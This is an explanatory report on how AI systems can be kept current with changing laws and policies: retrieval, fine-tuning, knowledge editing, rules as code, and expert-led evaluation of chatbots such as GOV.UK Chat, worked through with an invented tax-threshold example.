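*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes an approach in which a platform puts its guidelines in a language model's input, so that the platform only has to edit that text when its rules change. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for this purpose. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons over it and returns a label for each post with an explanation.

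The input may also include sample posts that do and don't break the rules, which *Policy-as-Prompt* presents as a way to help the model apply the rules. The forum has to update these samples too. If it leaves in a knife sale marked as acceptable, the model gets contradictory instructions.

Switching to a written policy can also lose unwritten rules. The forum's moderators may always have let members ask where to get a knife sharpened, and the classifier learned this from their decisions. If the new policy bans only "posts about selling knives or similar items", a language model has to guess how far "similar items" extends based on its general training, in which knives often appear as weapons. *Policy-as-Prompt* argues that policy writers and system builders therefore need to work closely together, although platforms have traditionally separated these jobs. It also warns that models are sensitive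 to a prompt's structure and formatting, so two versions that mean the same to a moderator may produce different decisions.

Neumann and Turk argue that a written policy cannot fully control a model's behaviour, and they expect this to remain true even if models become cheaper, less biased and better in languages other than English. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, GPT-3.5 did almost as well without the policy as with it, which supports their argument for that older model. GPT-4o's score fell much more without the policy, so the extent of the problem depends on the model. A model can also answer wrongly with the right text in its input, as one did in TempoMed-Bench after finding the current guideline.

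The forum can measure the effect by having the model label 1,000 of the forum's own posts under both the old and the new policy. If 40 of them are knife sales, exactly those 40 labels should change. Suppose only 32 of them do, along with 15 others. The model has then let eight banned posts through, perhaps because it still applies the standard of harm it learned in training. The 15 other changes may be side effects of the new wording or ordinary variation between runs. Running the old policy twice would help to tell these apart.

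### Specialist and general models

A deployer could instead train a smaller model on its own field. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, a white paper by Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop from Cambridge Judge Business School, makes a strong case for this. The paper's small specialist model scored 16 percentage points higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at classifying documents on anti-money-laundering rules.

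The white paper also gives the difference as a relative gain of 38%, which implies scores of about 42 for Gemini and 58 for the specialist. On cryptocurrency documents, the specialist led general models by 21 points, a relative gain of 72%, which implies scores of about 29 for the general models and 50 for the specialist. The specialist's lead was larger in this newer field, but its score was lower. In both fields, it left many errors for human reviewers to find.

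The specialist costs about one eightieth as much to run, and a single graphics processor can handle roughly 250,000 pages a day. It also answers the same question far more consistently, which is useful for audits. But a model that consistently puts a document in the wrong category would still score zero on pass^k.

The white paper carries the logo of Regulatory Genome, whose model won the comparison, and calls that model "our specialised small language model", so Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop have an interest in the result. The task may also have favoured the winning model. Sorting documents into fixed categories depends on conventions, such as where to file a rule that concerns both customer checks and record-keeping. A model trained on labelled documents can learn these conventions, while a general model has only the conventions described in its instructions. In RuleArena, a single worked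 example raised GPT-4o's score from 2% to 32%, which shows how much examples can help.

General models have also improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 51% in single trials on CAR-bench, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2. CAR-bench tests a different task, so these scores don't show that a newer model would close the 16-point gap, but that gap was measured against a model from 2025.

By contrast, on TempoMed-Bench, the specialised medical model MedGemma-27B chose the current recommendation less often than the general-purpose GPT-5. MedGemma answered "I don't know" far more often, but even when the models chose a recommendation, MedGemma was right 71% of the time and GPT-5 80%. This shows that a specialised model doesn't always do better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because GPT-5 is probably much larger.

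The specialist has the same weakness as the forum's old classifier, because its rules are in its weights. If a compliance team adds a category, it can give a general model the definition the same day, but the specialist may not be able to apply the category until someone has labelled enough documents to retrain it. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop tested whether training a small model on many sets of categories would help it with sets it had never seen. The trained model scored 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for Mistral 3 Instruct, an open model without that training. They suggest using such a model to prepare labelled data for a new field, then training a more accurate specialist on that data.

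## Supplying the current rule to the model

A deployer can give a model a new rule in several ways. Retrieval or web search puts the rule in the model's input. Further training or knowledge editing puts it in the weights, though knowledge editing alters only the weights behind a particular fact. The deployer can also write the rule as a computer program for the model to call, an approach known as rules as code.

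An invented tax rule shows how these remedies differ. Suppose a person must file a tax return if their income for the year exceeds €12,000, and a couple filing together must do so if their joint income exceeds twice that amount. From the 2027 tax year, the threshold for one person rises to €15,000. A single florist earns €13,500 in both 2026 and 2027. In March 2027 she asks a tax assistant whether she has to file a return. She means for 2026, so the answer is yes. When she asks again in March 2028, she means for 2027, so the answer is no.

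| Remedy | What changes | When a new rule takes effect | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval or web search | The model's input | As soon as the search returns the new text | Old and new pages coexist |
| Further training | Potentially all the weights | After someone has collected examples, trained the model and tested it again | Other knowledge may suffer |
| Knowledge editing | A small part of the weights | As soon as the edited model goes into use | What follows from the fact stays the same |
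| Rules as code | A program outside the model | On the date written into the program | Someone has to translate the rule, and the model has to pass on the right inputs |

### Getting the right page

Retrieval fails if nobody has updated the source, as with the English translation of the German Civil Code that lagged years behind the original. Search engines can also serve a saved copy of a page after the original has changed. The lag may go unnoticed for a long time. If the tax assistant's copy of the official guidance predates the change, the florist still gets the right answer in March 2027, because the old threshold applies to her 2026 return, but she gets the wrong one a year later.

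The old page has to stay in the source after an update, because the florist needs it for her 2026 return. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, says in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (March 2026) that IRS.gov, the US tax authority's website, has to carry information that was true in 2020 as well as information for 2025, although the law changed a great deal in between. A chatbot that draws on the site to answer a general question about deductions may list some that no longer apply.

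Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how such a mixture affects search results. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024, picked out sentences in which a fact had changed, and had language models write 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their search engine held both versions of the articles. Its first five results included a page with the current answer for 87% of the questions and a page with the outdated answer for 88%.

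Giving newer pages more weight reduced the second figure to 50%, but the first also fell, to 70%, so even a model that read perfectly would have lacked the current page for 30% of the questions. *When Old Facts Return* (2026), a study of systems that store changing facts, likewise warns that sorting results by recency can sacrifice relevance. For example, last week's notice about fuel duty could push the page on filing thresholds out of the results. One of the methods in that study sorts statements by when the system took them in, so if the tax office moved its website and the assistant read every page again, guidance from 2020 would be treated as new.

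A document's date is a poor guide to when its rules apply. *NuggetIndex* (2026) notes that a document from 2023 may discuss events of 2020, while one from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022. Regulations are easier to handle than most documents because they often give their effective dates in standard wording or in the accompanying data, as *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes. A system can filter by those dates, and doing so raised accuracy considerably on the German statutory cases.

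Systems can also record how versions of a document relate to each other. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites VersionRAG, which keeps a graph of each document's versions and uses it to direct the search. VersionRAG scored 90% on a set of questions about document versions, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

A search can miss the right version of a law even when the archive contains it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had models search an archive of historical Thai law. For amended sections, searching gave the models only 44% of the score gain they got from being given the right version. For repealed sections, it gave them 59%.

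### Old and new text in the same input

Since the search often returns both versions, the model may have to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. The input included the current date, the date of each page, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. Given the current passage and two irrelevant ones, the model answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. Adding a single outdated passage lowered the correct answers to 81% and raised the wrong ones to 15%. Without an outdated passage, accuracy stayed at 93% even with six irrelevant passages.

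The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current passage came first and 75% when it came last. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B was right 42% of the time when the current passage came first and 70% when it came last. A deployer that switches models may therefore have to test the order again.

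Ouyang and colleagues consider it a limitation that their outdated passages closely resembled the current ones, because they were earlier versions of the same article. For statutes, this resemblance makes the test more realistic, since an amendment may change a single number. However, the models they tested are old, and newer ones may cope better. In a related test in *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 two contradictory passages and asked it to report both answers and explain the conflict. It still had trouble, scoring 60 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 67 when one was not. A tax assistant that noticed such a conflict could ask the florist which year she meant.

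### Reading the new rule and repeating the old one

A model given only the current text of a rule may still answer from stored knowledge. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested this in *BLT* with sections of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. They made a small but legally significant change to a subsection, such as raising a number by one or replacing "shall" with "may", and asked the model for the exact text of that subsection. In 1,000 trials, Claude 2.1 returned the original wording 17 times and GPT-4-turbo 44 times. GPT-4o, tested later, did so 10 times.

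On inputs of up to 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4o gave the correct amended text in 94 of 100 trials. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, it did so in 28 of 100, and only one of the 72 failures returned the original wording. The models tested, which are now outdated, more often returned the wrong subsection. GPT-4o did about as badly on unamended sections in inputs of that length, so the main problem was finding a passage in a long input. Even so, returning the old wording 1% of the time is too often, because a lawyer who pastes in an amended statute and gets the old one back may well not notice.

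Newer models nearly always answer from supplied text even when it contradicts their training, at least in simple cases. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

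When the models had already given their own answer and then saw the contradicting sentence, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Both models accepted the contradicting sentence about 95% of the time on obscure subjects but only about 71% of the time on the best-known ones. So if the florist gets the old threshold from an assistant, finds the new one on the tax office's website and pastes it into the chat, the assistant may stick to its first answer, especially if the old threshold was widely known. The assistant can avoid this by searching before it first answers.

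Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the document every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%. Jeripity Venkata suggests that telling a model to check unverified sources against its own knowledge may protect it from false information. On a question about an amended rule, the same instruction could lead the model to apply the old rule.

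GPT-5.2 followed the supplied text less reliably in the test by Sun and colleagues. Although the prompt told it to rely solely on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage contradicted its training knowledge in an implausible way than when the two agreed. The contradiction hardly affected its performance when it only had to copy a sentence. The implausible passages were absurd. One attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. Amendments are seldom that strange, but a threshold that rose tenfold might look like a typing error. Repeating the passage in the input made models rely on it more, and a deployer could easily try this.

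Smaller models are less predictable. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to answer more often from stored knowledge, although the pattern varied between model families. For Qwen3-14B, rewording the question alone changed the share of answers that came from stored knowledge by up to 95 percentage points. All 31 models followed the supplied text more often when it was a fluent passage of about 120 tokens than when it was a bare statement, so the full text of a section will probably work better than a one-line summary.

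Most of these experiments used false statements about stable facts, which a model arguably should resist, unlike updates to rules that have changed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a keynote lecture, reports that supplied text was least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute, where it is most needed. Jeripity Venkata gives the correlation in the underlying 2024 study as −0.27, which is modest.

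Current models thus still sometimes use stored knowledge instead of the supplied text, mostly after they have committed to an answer or when the text looks implausible. But a model that accepts a false sentence in a document 99% of the time will probably accept an outdated page just as readily, even if it had learned the current rule.

A model can also misread a current page. Julie Siegel, a former deputy chief of staff at the US Treasury, told CBS News that it might wrongly take the heading "No tax on overtime" on an IRS form to mean that nobody owes tax on overtime pay.

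### Training the model further

Further training can teach a skill quickly. Blair-Stanek and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 9,900 examples of finding and copying legal text, and its accuracy on the amended sections rose from 56% to 100%. The skill carried over somewhat to the harder task of applying tax provisions to the facts of a case, where accuracy rose from 54.3% to 60.9% on 276 cases.

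This training taught the model to read the text in its input rather than any new rule, so it would help with next year's amendments too. To teach the model the €15,000 threshold itself, the deployer would have to write examples that state the new threshold in many ways, apply it to different incomes and keep the old one for 2026. If only half the examples mentioned a year, the model could easily learn that the answer is €15,000 whatever the year. The deployer would also have to check that the model had learned the new joint threshold of €30,000, and would have to repeat all this work after the next change.

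The gain in the tax cases shows that training can help beyond the exact task in the examples, but it doesn't show whether a model that learns a new amount will also update what follows from it, or what the model will forget. When Lazaridou and colleagues kept training models on new articles in their 2021 experiments, the models became worse at predicting older text. A model updated for the florist could similarly learn the 2027 threshold but forget the one for 2026.

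### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid retraining by calculating a small change to the weights that makes the model give a new answer to one question. This is difficult because some facts depend on others. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should also change, but the athlete's nationality should not.

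*SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method of the same name and compares it with two other methods on 100 single edits of facts about well-known subjects. The table shows the percentage of follow-up questions that the edited model answered correctly.

| Follow-up question about | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence of the new fact | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Something one step on from the new fact | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
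| The new fact, reached through another subject | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The new fact, under another name for the subject | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Facts the edit should preserve | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Other facts about the same subject | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

If the edit moves a player to a new club, a question one step on would be which city the player's club is in. If the player is married to a singer, a question through another subject would be which club the singer's husband plays for. None of the methods answered any question of the second kind correctly. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category, and even the best method updated only about a quarter of them.

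MEMIT also destroyed most of the knowledge it should have preserved. The newer methods scored 100% on preservation, but they correctly answered only 50% to 60% of the questions about other facts on the same subject, so the preservation score doesn't rule out side effects.

An edited tax assistant might therefore give €15,000 as the threshold for one person but still give €24,000 for a couple, although the couple's threshold is simply double. Also, if the new amount replaces the old one everywhere, the florist will hear in March 2027 that she doesn't have to file, and she'll miss her 2026 return. Editing suits facts that have one value at a time, but a tax assistant needs the value for each year. Editing also requires access to the model's weights, so a deployer that uses ChatGPT or Claude over the internet can't do it.

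### Moving the rule into a program

The filing rule fits in two lines:

threshold(year) = €12,000 up to 2026, €15,000 from 2027

must file = income > threshold(year) × number of people filing together

For the florist, 13,500 is more than 12,000 but less than 15,000, so the program returns yes for 2026 and no for 2027. A programmer can add the new amount as soon as the law passes, months before it applies, and the joint threshold updates automatically. The old amount stays in place for late returns.

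People wrote law as code long before language models. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) traces the practice back to a 1986 version of the British Nationality Act in the programming language Prolog, and mentions PolicyEngine-US, whose developers maintain several years of US tax rules by hand. The Australian state of New South Wales put its Community Gaming Regulation into code in 2020, and its consumer agency built a compliance tool from that code, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that American companies use similar programs in their consumer tax software, but that the need to translate statutes by hand limits the approach.

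Language models can now do much of the work of translating rules into code. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system that turned US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code. On tax returns that accountants had prepared independently, covering 26 forms, the program was right 100% of the time, compared with 66% for the best language model on its own. But the program has to do the calculating. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that pasting rules into GPT-4o's prompt as Prolog code did not significantly improve its reasoning.

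Such a program can score perfectly on one set of returns and still give wrong answers after the next amendment. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* describes a 2026 system for US tax that also used independently written returns. The system covered a single tax year and left out earlier versions of the statutes and transitional provisions, which set out who may stay under an old rule and for how long. If the act in the example let people with a business year from July to June use the old threshold until June 2027, the two-line program would give some of them the wrong answer.

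Someone also has to check each update. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to have GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write code for the 2021 tax rules, in some cases starting from the 2020 program. The models produced ten candidates for each request, but the researchers had no existing set of correct tax results to help them pick the best one. An accountant can work out a few cases by hand when a single threshold changes, but writing test cases for a reform that touches dozens of forms may take longer than writing the code.

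The model still has to supply the program's inputs. If it misreads the florist's March 2027 question as being about 2027, the program will calculate the answer for the wrong year. If she received a grant during the year, the model has to decide whether to count it as income, unless the program covers that too. Some conditions can't be written as code. A program can check whether a tenant objected two months before the end of the notice period, but not whether eviction would be a hardship.

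### Which remedy for which rule

Code is the best choice for rules that consist of amounts, dates and clear conditions, such as tax thresholds, baggage fees and benefit rates, if enough people ask about them to justify writing and testing it. Code would have prevented the arithmetic mistakes that models made on the airline and tax problems in RuleArena. It would also have prevented them from missing conditions if the program had required an input for each one.

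Retrieval suits rules that need interpretation and the many local ones that nobody will ever turn into code, such as a cooperative's articles. It's also the quickest remedy when a rule changes unexpectedly. It works best when the archive records each rule version's start and end dates and the search uses them. Without those dates, someone has to remove or label superseded pages.

Further training is better reserved for skills and conventions that outlast particular rules, such as copying a section accurately, sorting documents into a firm's categories or asking which tax year a customer means. Knowledge editing is of little use in law or tax at present, because most rules there have a history and consequences. It might be adequate for an isolated fact in an open-weight model that has to work without search or other tools.

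A good tax assistant would combine several of these methods. When the florist asks whether she has to file, it would ask which year she means, pass the year and her income to the program, and retrieve that year's guidance so she can check the answer.

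## How subject-matter experts find the gaps

An AI tax assistant can retrieve the right guidance, calculate correctly and still leave out the condition that decides a case. Most readers won't notice, because the answer is fluent and everything in it may be true. Finding such gaps takes a subject-matter expert, someone qualified in the relevant field, such as a tax lawyer or a physician.

### What an expert notices

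A general reviewer can check whether an answer is clear, addresses the question and agrees with the page it links to, but an expert also knows what the answer should have contained. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body of tax specialists, asked GOV.UK Chat whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, and the chatbot said it would not. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving no money. A layperson would probably find the chatbot's answer more natural than the correct one.

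Some answers would be correct if the user lived somewhere else. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reviewer who compares such an answer with its source may find that they match perfectly, even though the answer is wrong for the user because the source covers England and the user lives in Scotland.

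Outdated figures are also easy to miss, because an old fee looks as plausible as a new one. Broome (2026), in *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, gives an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI summary gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, registering a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online.

Checking a second source doesn't always reveal an error. The British tax authority, HMRC, investigated why search engines and AI summaries were giving businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax. Rees reports in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that HMRC traced the error to one website that others had copied. A general reviewer could have found several pages that confirmed the wrong date, while a tax specialist would have gone straight to the official page.

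### Testing a rule change before it takes effect

Expert review does most good before a new rule applies, when nobody has yet acted on a wrong answer. Take the invented filing rule again, with a threshold that rises from €12,000 to €15,000 for the 2027 tax year. A deployer could test the change as follows:

1. Watch the official source. Someone follows both the statute site and the tax office's guidance, because the act usually appears first. GOV.UK's publishing system already sends every new or changed page to the chatbot's search index, according to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of October 2025. A similar message could alert an expert.
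2. Compare the versions. A program marks every difference between the old and new text.
3. Decide whether the change is substantive. An expert asks whether anyone would now get a different answer. The length of the amendment is a poor guide, as the Thai bankruptcy law showed.
4. Write questions whose answers differ between the versions, and a few whose answers stay the same.
5. Have experts approve them. A second expert answers each question from the statute before seeing the proposed answer. This is more than a formality, since legal experts accepted only 312 of the 697 German questions they reviewed.
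6. Run the questions before the effective date. The deployer loads the new text into a copy of the system, sets its clock to 2027 and asks each question several times.
7. Correct the cause. If the search missed the new page, the index needs work. If the page was in the input and the model ignored it, the deployer can change the instructions or remove competing documents.
8. Run the questions again, together with the rest of the test set, the fixed collection of questions with expert-approved answers. A correction for one rule can spoil the answers on another. The deployer repeats the run on the live system when the rule takes effect, in case it still uses a saved copy of the old page.

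The questions for the filing rule might look like this. The middle columns show what a system would answer if it applied one threshold to every year.

| Must they file? | Old threshold | New threshold | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, €13,500 in 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Single, €13,500 in 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Couple, €28,000 jointly in 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Single, exactly €15,000 in 2027 | Yes | No | No |
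| Single, €20,000 in 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single, €13,500, no year given | Yes | No | Ask which year |

A system that has replaced €12,000 with €15,000 for every year gets the 2027 question right and the 2026 question wrong. The couple's case catches a system that has updated the single threshold but not the joint one. The €20,000 case has the same answer under both rules, but it would catch a system that had started telling everyone not to file.

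Software can run much of an evaluation. The Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* takes questions with expected outputs, generates GOV.UK Chat's actual outputs and compares the two. People still have to choose the questions and decide what the right answers are.

### Writing rare cases

To test a threshold, an expert writes one case just below it, one exactly on it and one just above it. The correct answer to the case on the threshold depends on the rule's wording, since "more than €15,000" and "€15,000 or more" differ only at exactly €15,000. Rounded incomes picked at random would seldom test this difference.

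To test exceptions, the expert can start from a rule and ask who is exempt, such as a tenant who missed the deadline to object but whose landlord's letter left out the right to do so. The expert can then give the model two cases that differ only in whether the letter included that right. If the model gives both tenants the same answer, it has either missed the exception or applied it to everyone.

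Experts have to be more selective when testing how rules interact. Ten yes-or-no conditions form 45 pairs, but a tenancy lawyer can strike out most of them because the two conditions are unrelated. The pair of conditions under which a tenant wins but still pays the court costs would stay on the list. The expert then writes a case for each remaining pair, and for any group of three known to cause trouble in practice.

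The test cases should also include questions worded as someone who doesn't know the rule would ask them. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat a basic question about tax on rental income. The answer correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the registration deadline, but it didn't say that landlords can choose to deduct their actual expenses instead of using the allowance. It also didn't mention Making Tax Digital, new reporting rules that from April 2026 covered landlords earning over £50,000. When Which? asked about Making Tax Digital by name, the chatbot gave a detailed answer with dates and thresholds. The search could evidently find the guidance, but only a landlord who already knew about the rules would have asked for it. Testers who used only tax-law terms in their questions would have missed this failure.

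Another useful technique is to leave a decisive fact out of the question. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked a chatbot whether a pensioner with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, a state contribution to heating bills, but didn't mention whether the person had other income. The chatbot began with a confident no and later suggested checking the threshold. Its answer is right if the pension is the person's only income, but the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000. For the test set, an expert would specify that a good answer either explains that the result depends on total taxable income before reaching a conclusion, or asks about other income.

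### How GOV.UK Chat reached 90%

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, has published an unusual amount about how it tested its chatbot. In its 2023 pilot, which used GPT-3.5, human experts assessed a sample of answers for accuracy and completeness. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers fell short of the accuracy a government site needs. GDS later moved to Anthropic's Claude models and rebuilt much of the system around them.

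The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains the design. A program filters GOV.UK's pages, splits them by heading and stores the sections in a search index. When a user asks a question, the search selects sections with a similar meaning and ranks them partly by document type, so that current guidance comes before less relevant material. The model then has to answer from those sections alone and cite them. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer. A check can then block the answer before the user sees it.

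GDS judged each new version by six criteria. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | How an answer on childcare support could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Follow the retrieved GOV.UK content | It gives an income limit from stored knowledge |
| Relevance and answer rate | Address the question and handle out-of-scope ones correctly | It declines although the guidance covers the question |
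| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives the wrong income limit |
| Factual completeness | Include all necessary details | It omits the income limit |
| Reliability | Perform consistently | It mentions the limit only in some runs |
| Reputational safety | Avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content | It lectures the parent about working |

An answer can be grounded in the retrieved text and still be incomplete. If the search returns a section on how to apply but not the one on income, the model can omit the income limit. An expert who knows that the limit exists will notice the omission, which a check that compares the answer only with the retrieved text will miss.

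The Government Digital Service (GDS) evaluated GOV.UK Chat with automated tests and manual reviews, and it also monitors live conversations. Content designers and subject-matter experts from several departments took part in the manual reviews. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and that reviewers scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand. In a second pilot, inside the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that were within the chatbot's scope.

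Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS credits both its data scientists and better underlying models but doesn't separate their contributions. It also doesn't say which sample produced either figure, so the 90% may not be based on the 1,084 pairs.

Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it "meets all the standards of published content". Many of the 10% of answers that fell short answered only part of the question. However, the chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

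The Government Digital Service made the chatbot available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to its report *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

### What Dan Neidle found at launch

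Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer who founded the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot a series of tax questions, and *The Times* published the results. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* describes two of them.

Neidle asked whether a £1,000 rise from £99,000 would affect his entitlement to tax-free childcare, a government contribution to childcare costs. The chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". In fact, the limit is £100,000 of adjusted net income, applied to each parent separately, according to *Childcare*, a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Murray, 2025).

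The conclusion may still have been right. The consultancy commentary *The model is not the service* (Bearing & Course Advisory, 2026) points out that parents lose eligibility only when they expect to earn more than £100,000, and the rise would take Neidle exactly to that figure. But the limit applies to adjusted net income, which isn't the same as salary. With £50 of taxable savings interest he would be over the limit, while a pension contribution could bring him back under it. A parent who believed the chatbot would see no reason to check their interest or pension contributions.

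Neidle also asked the chatbot whether he had to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. Its answer was that this depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. He called the answer "stupid" because a MacBook is not subject to that tax.

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told *The Times* that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than "the human context". His department disputed Neidle's framing and said the responses were appropriate, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

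That defence is hard to reconcile with GDS's own definition. Published guidance includes an income limit, so an answer that denies there is one cannot meet all the standards of published content, even if its conclusion is correct. Bearing & Course Advisory paraphrases the chatbot as denying a limit "affecting them at that level". That answer would be defensible, but LBC's quotation does not include those words.

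Neidle's questions don't refute the 90% figure, either. He chose them himself, and a specialist looking for errors will find more than a random sample would contain. The figure is also an average over all topics, and accuracy on tax, which GDS could measure separately, may well be lower. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found lower accuracy in its own tests, though it used a small sample and gave no percentage.

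Part of the reason may be that GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance but not HMRC's technical manuals. Because of this, ICAEW, the professional body for accountants, says in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that it may be unsuitable for complex questions. In July, Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) repeated the criticism of the answer about the sister's house and still gave about 90% as the government's figure.

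GDS won't write a fix just for the childcare answer. It rules out fixes aimed at specific questions because it has hundreds of thousands of pages to cover and wants improvements that work across all of them. An expert's finding has to lead to a more general correction, such as having the system look for income limits whenever someone asks about eligibility. This avoids a chatbot that answers a few well-known questions correctly but fails similar ones. However, a known error can stay live until the general correction works. A housing advice service with fifty pages of guidance would have less reason to wait for a general correction.

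### Turning expert knowledge into grading criteria

An expert who has read one bad answer can write down what a good one needs, so that other people or a model can grade later answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) did this for medicine, with 262 physicians writing 48,562 criteria for grading replies to 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply to a patient with chest pain might gain points for advising emergency care and lose points for telling the patient to wait until Monday. The score is the sum of the points earned, divided by the maximum possible.

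The same approach would work for Neidle's childcare question. With invented weights, the answer that LBC quotes would score as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| States that parents lose eligibility above £100,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that the limit concerns adjusted net income, not only salary | 6 | 0 |
| Says that a parent at exactly £100,000 remains eligible | 4 | 4 |
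| Denies that the scheme has an upper income limit | −10 | −10 |
| Total | 20 possible | −6 |

Inaccurate answers can score much higher under general criteria. In Which?'s *Can AI answer your money questions?*, researchers asked five AI tools 15 personal finance questions and gave each answer up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. An answer could in principle score 80 out of 100 with no points for accuracy. ChatGPT averaged 58% for accuracy and 66% for clarity. Such scores help consumers compare products, but they don't show a deployer which rule was missing.

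Scores from written criteria aren't comparable with GDS's accuracy figure. An answer missing one necessary detail could earn 18 out of 20 points, or 90%, from a grader, but GDS would count it as inaccurate.

Criteria can also encourage padding, because a longer answer has more chances to mention each required fact. The Open Data Institute found that some chatbots gave people too much unrelated information when answering questions about British government services. But telling the models to be more concise made their answers less factually accurate. An expert can limit padding by deducting points for irrelevant material and requiring the deciding condition near the beginning of the answer.

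### Checking a model judge against experts

Experts can't grade every answer after every change, so deployers often have a language model, called a model judge, apply the criteria. GDS does this for several aspects of answer quality, including factual precision (how much of what the answer states is correct) and factual recall (how much of what it should state is included). The deployer must then check whether the judge grades as the experts would.

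Suppose an expert and a model judge grade the same 100 answers.

| | Judge: accurate | Judge: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: accurate | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Expert: inaccurate | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, which sounds good. But both call 90% of answers accurate, so they would often agree even if the judge handed out its grades at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

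κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here chance would make both say "accurate" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "inaccurate" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so pₑ = 0.82. Then

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

The judge achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance agreement with the expert. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the expert more often, in 90% of cases, but its kappa would be zero.

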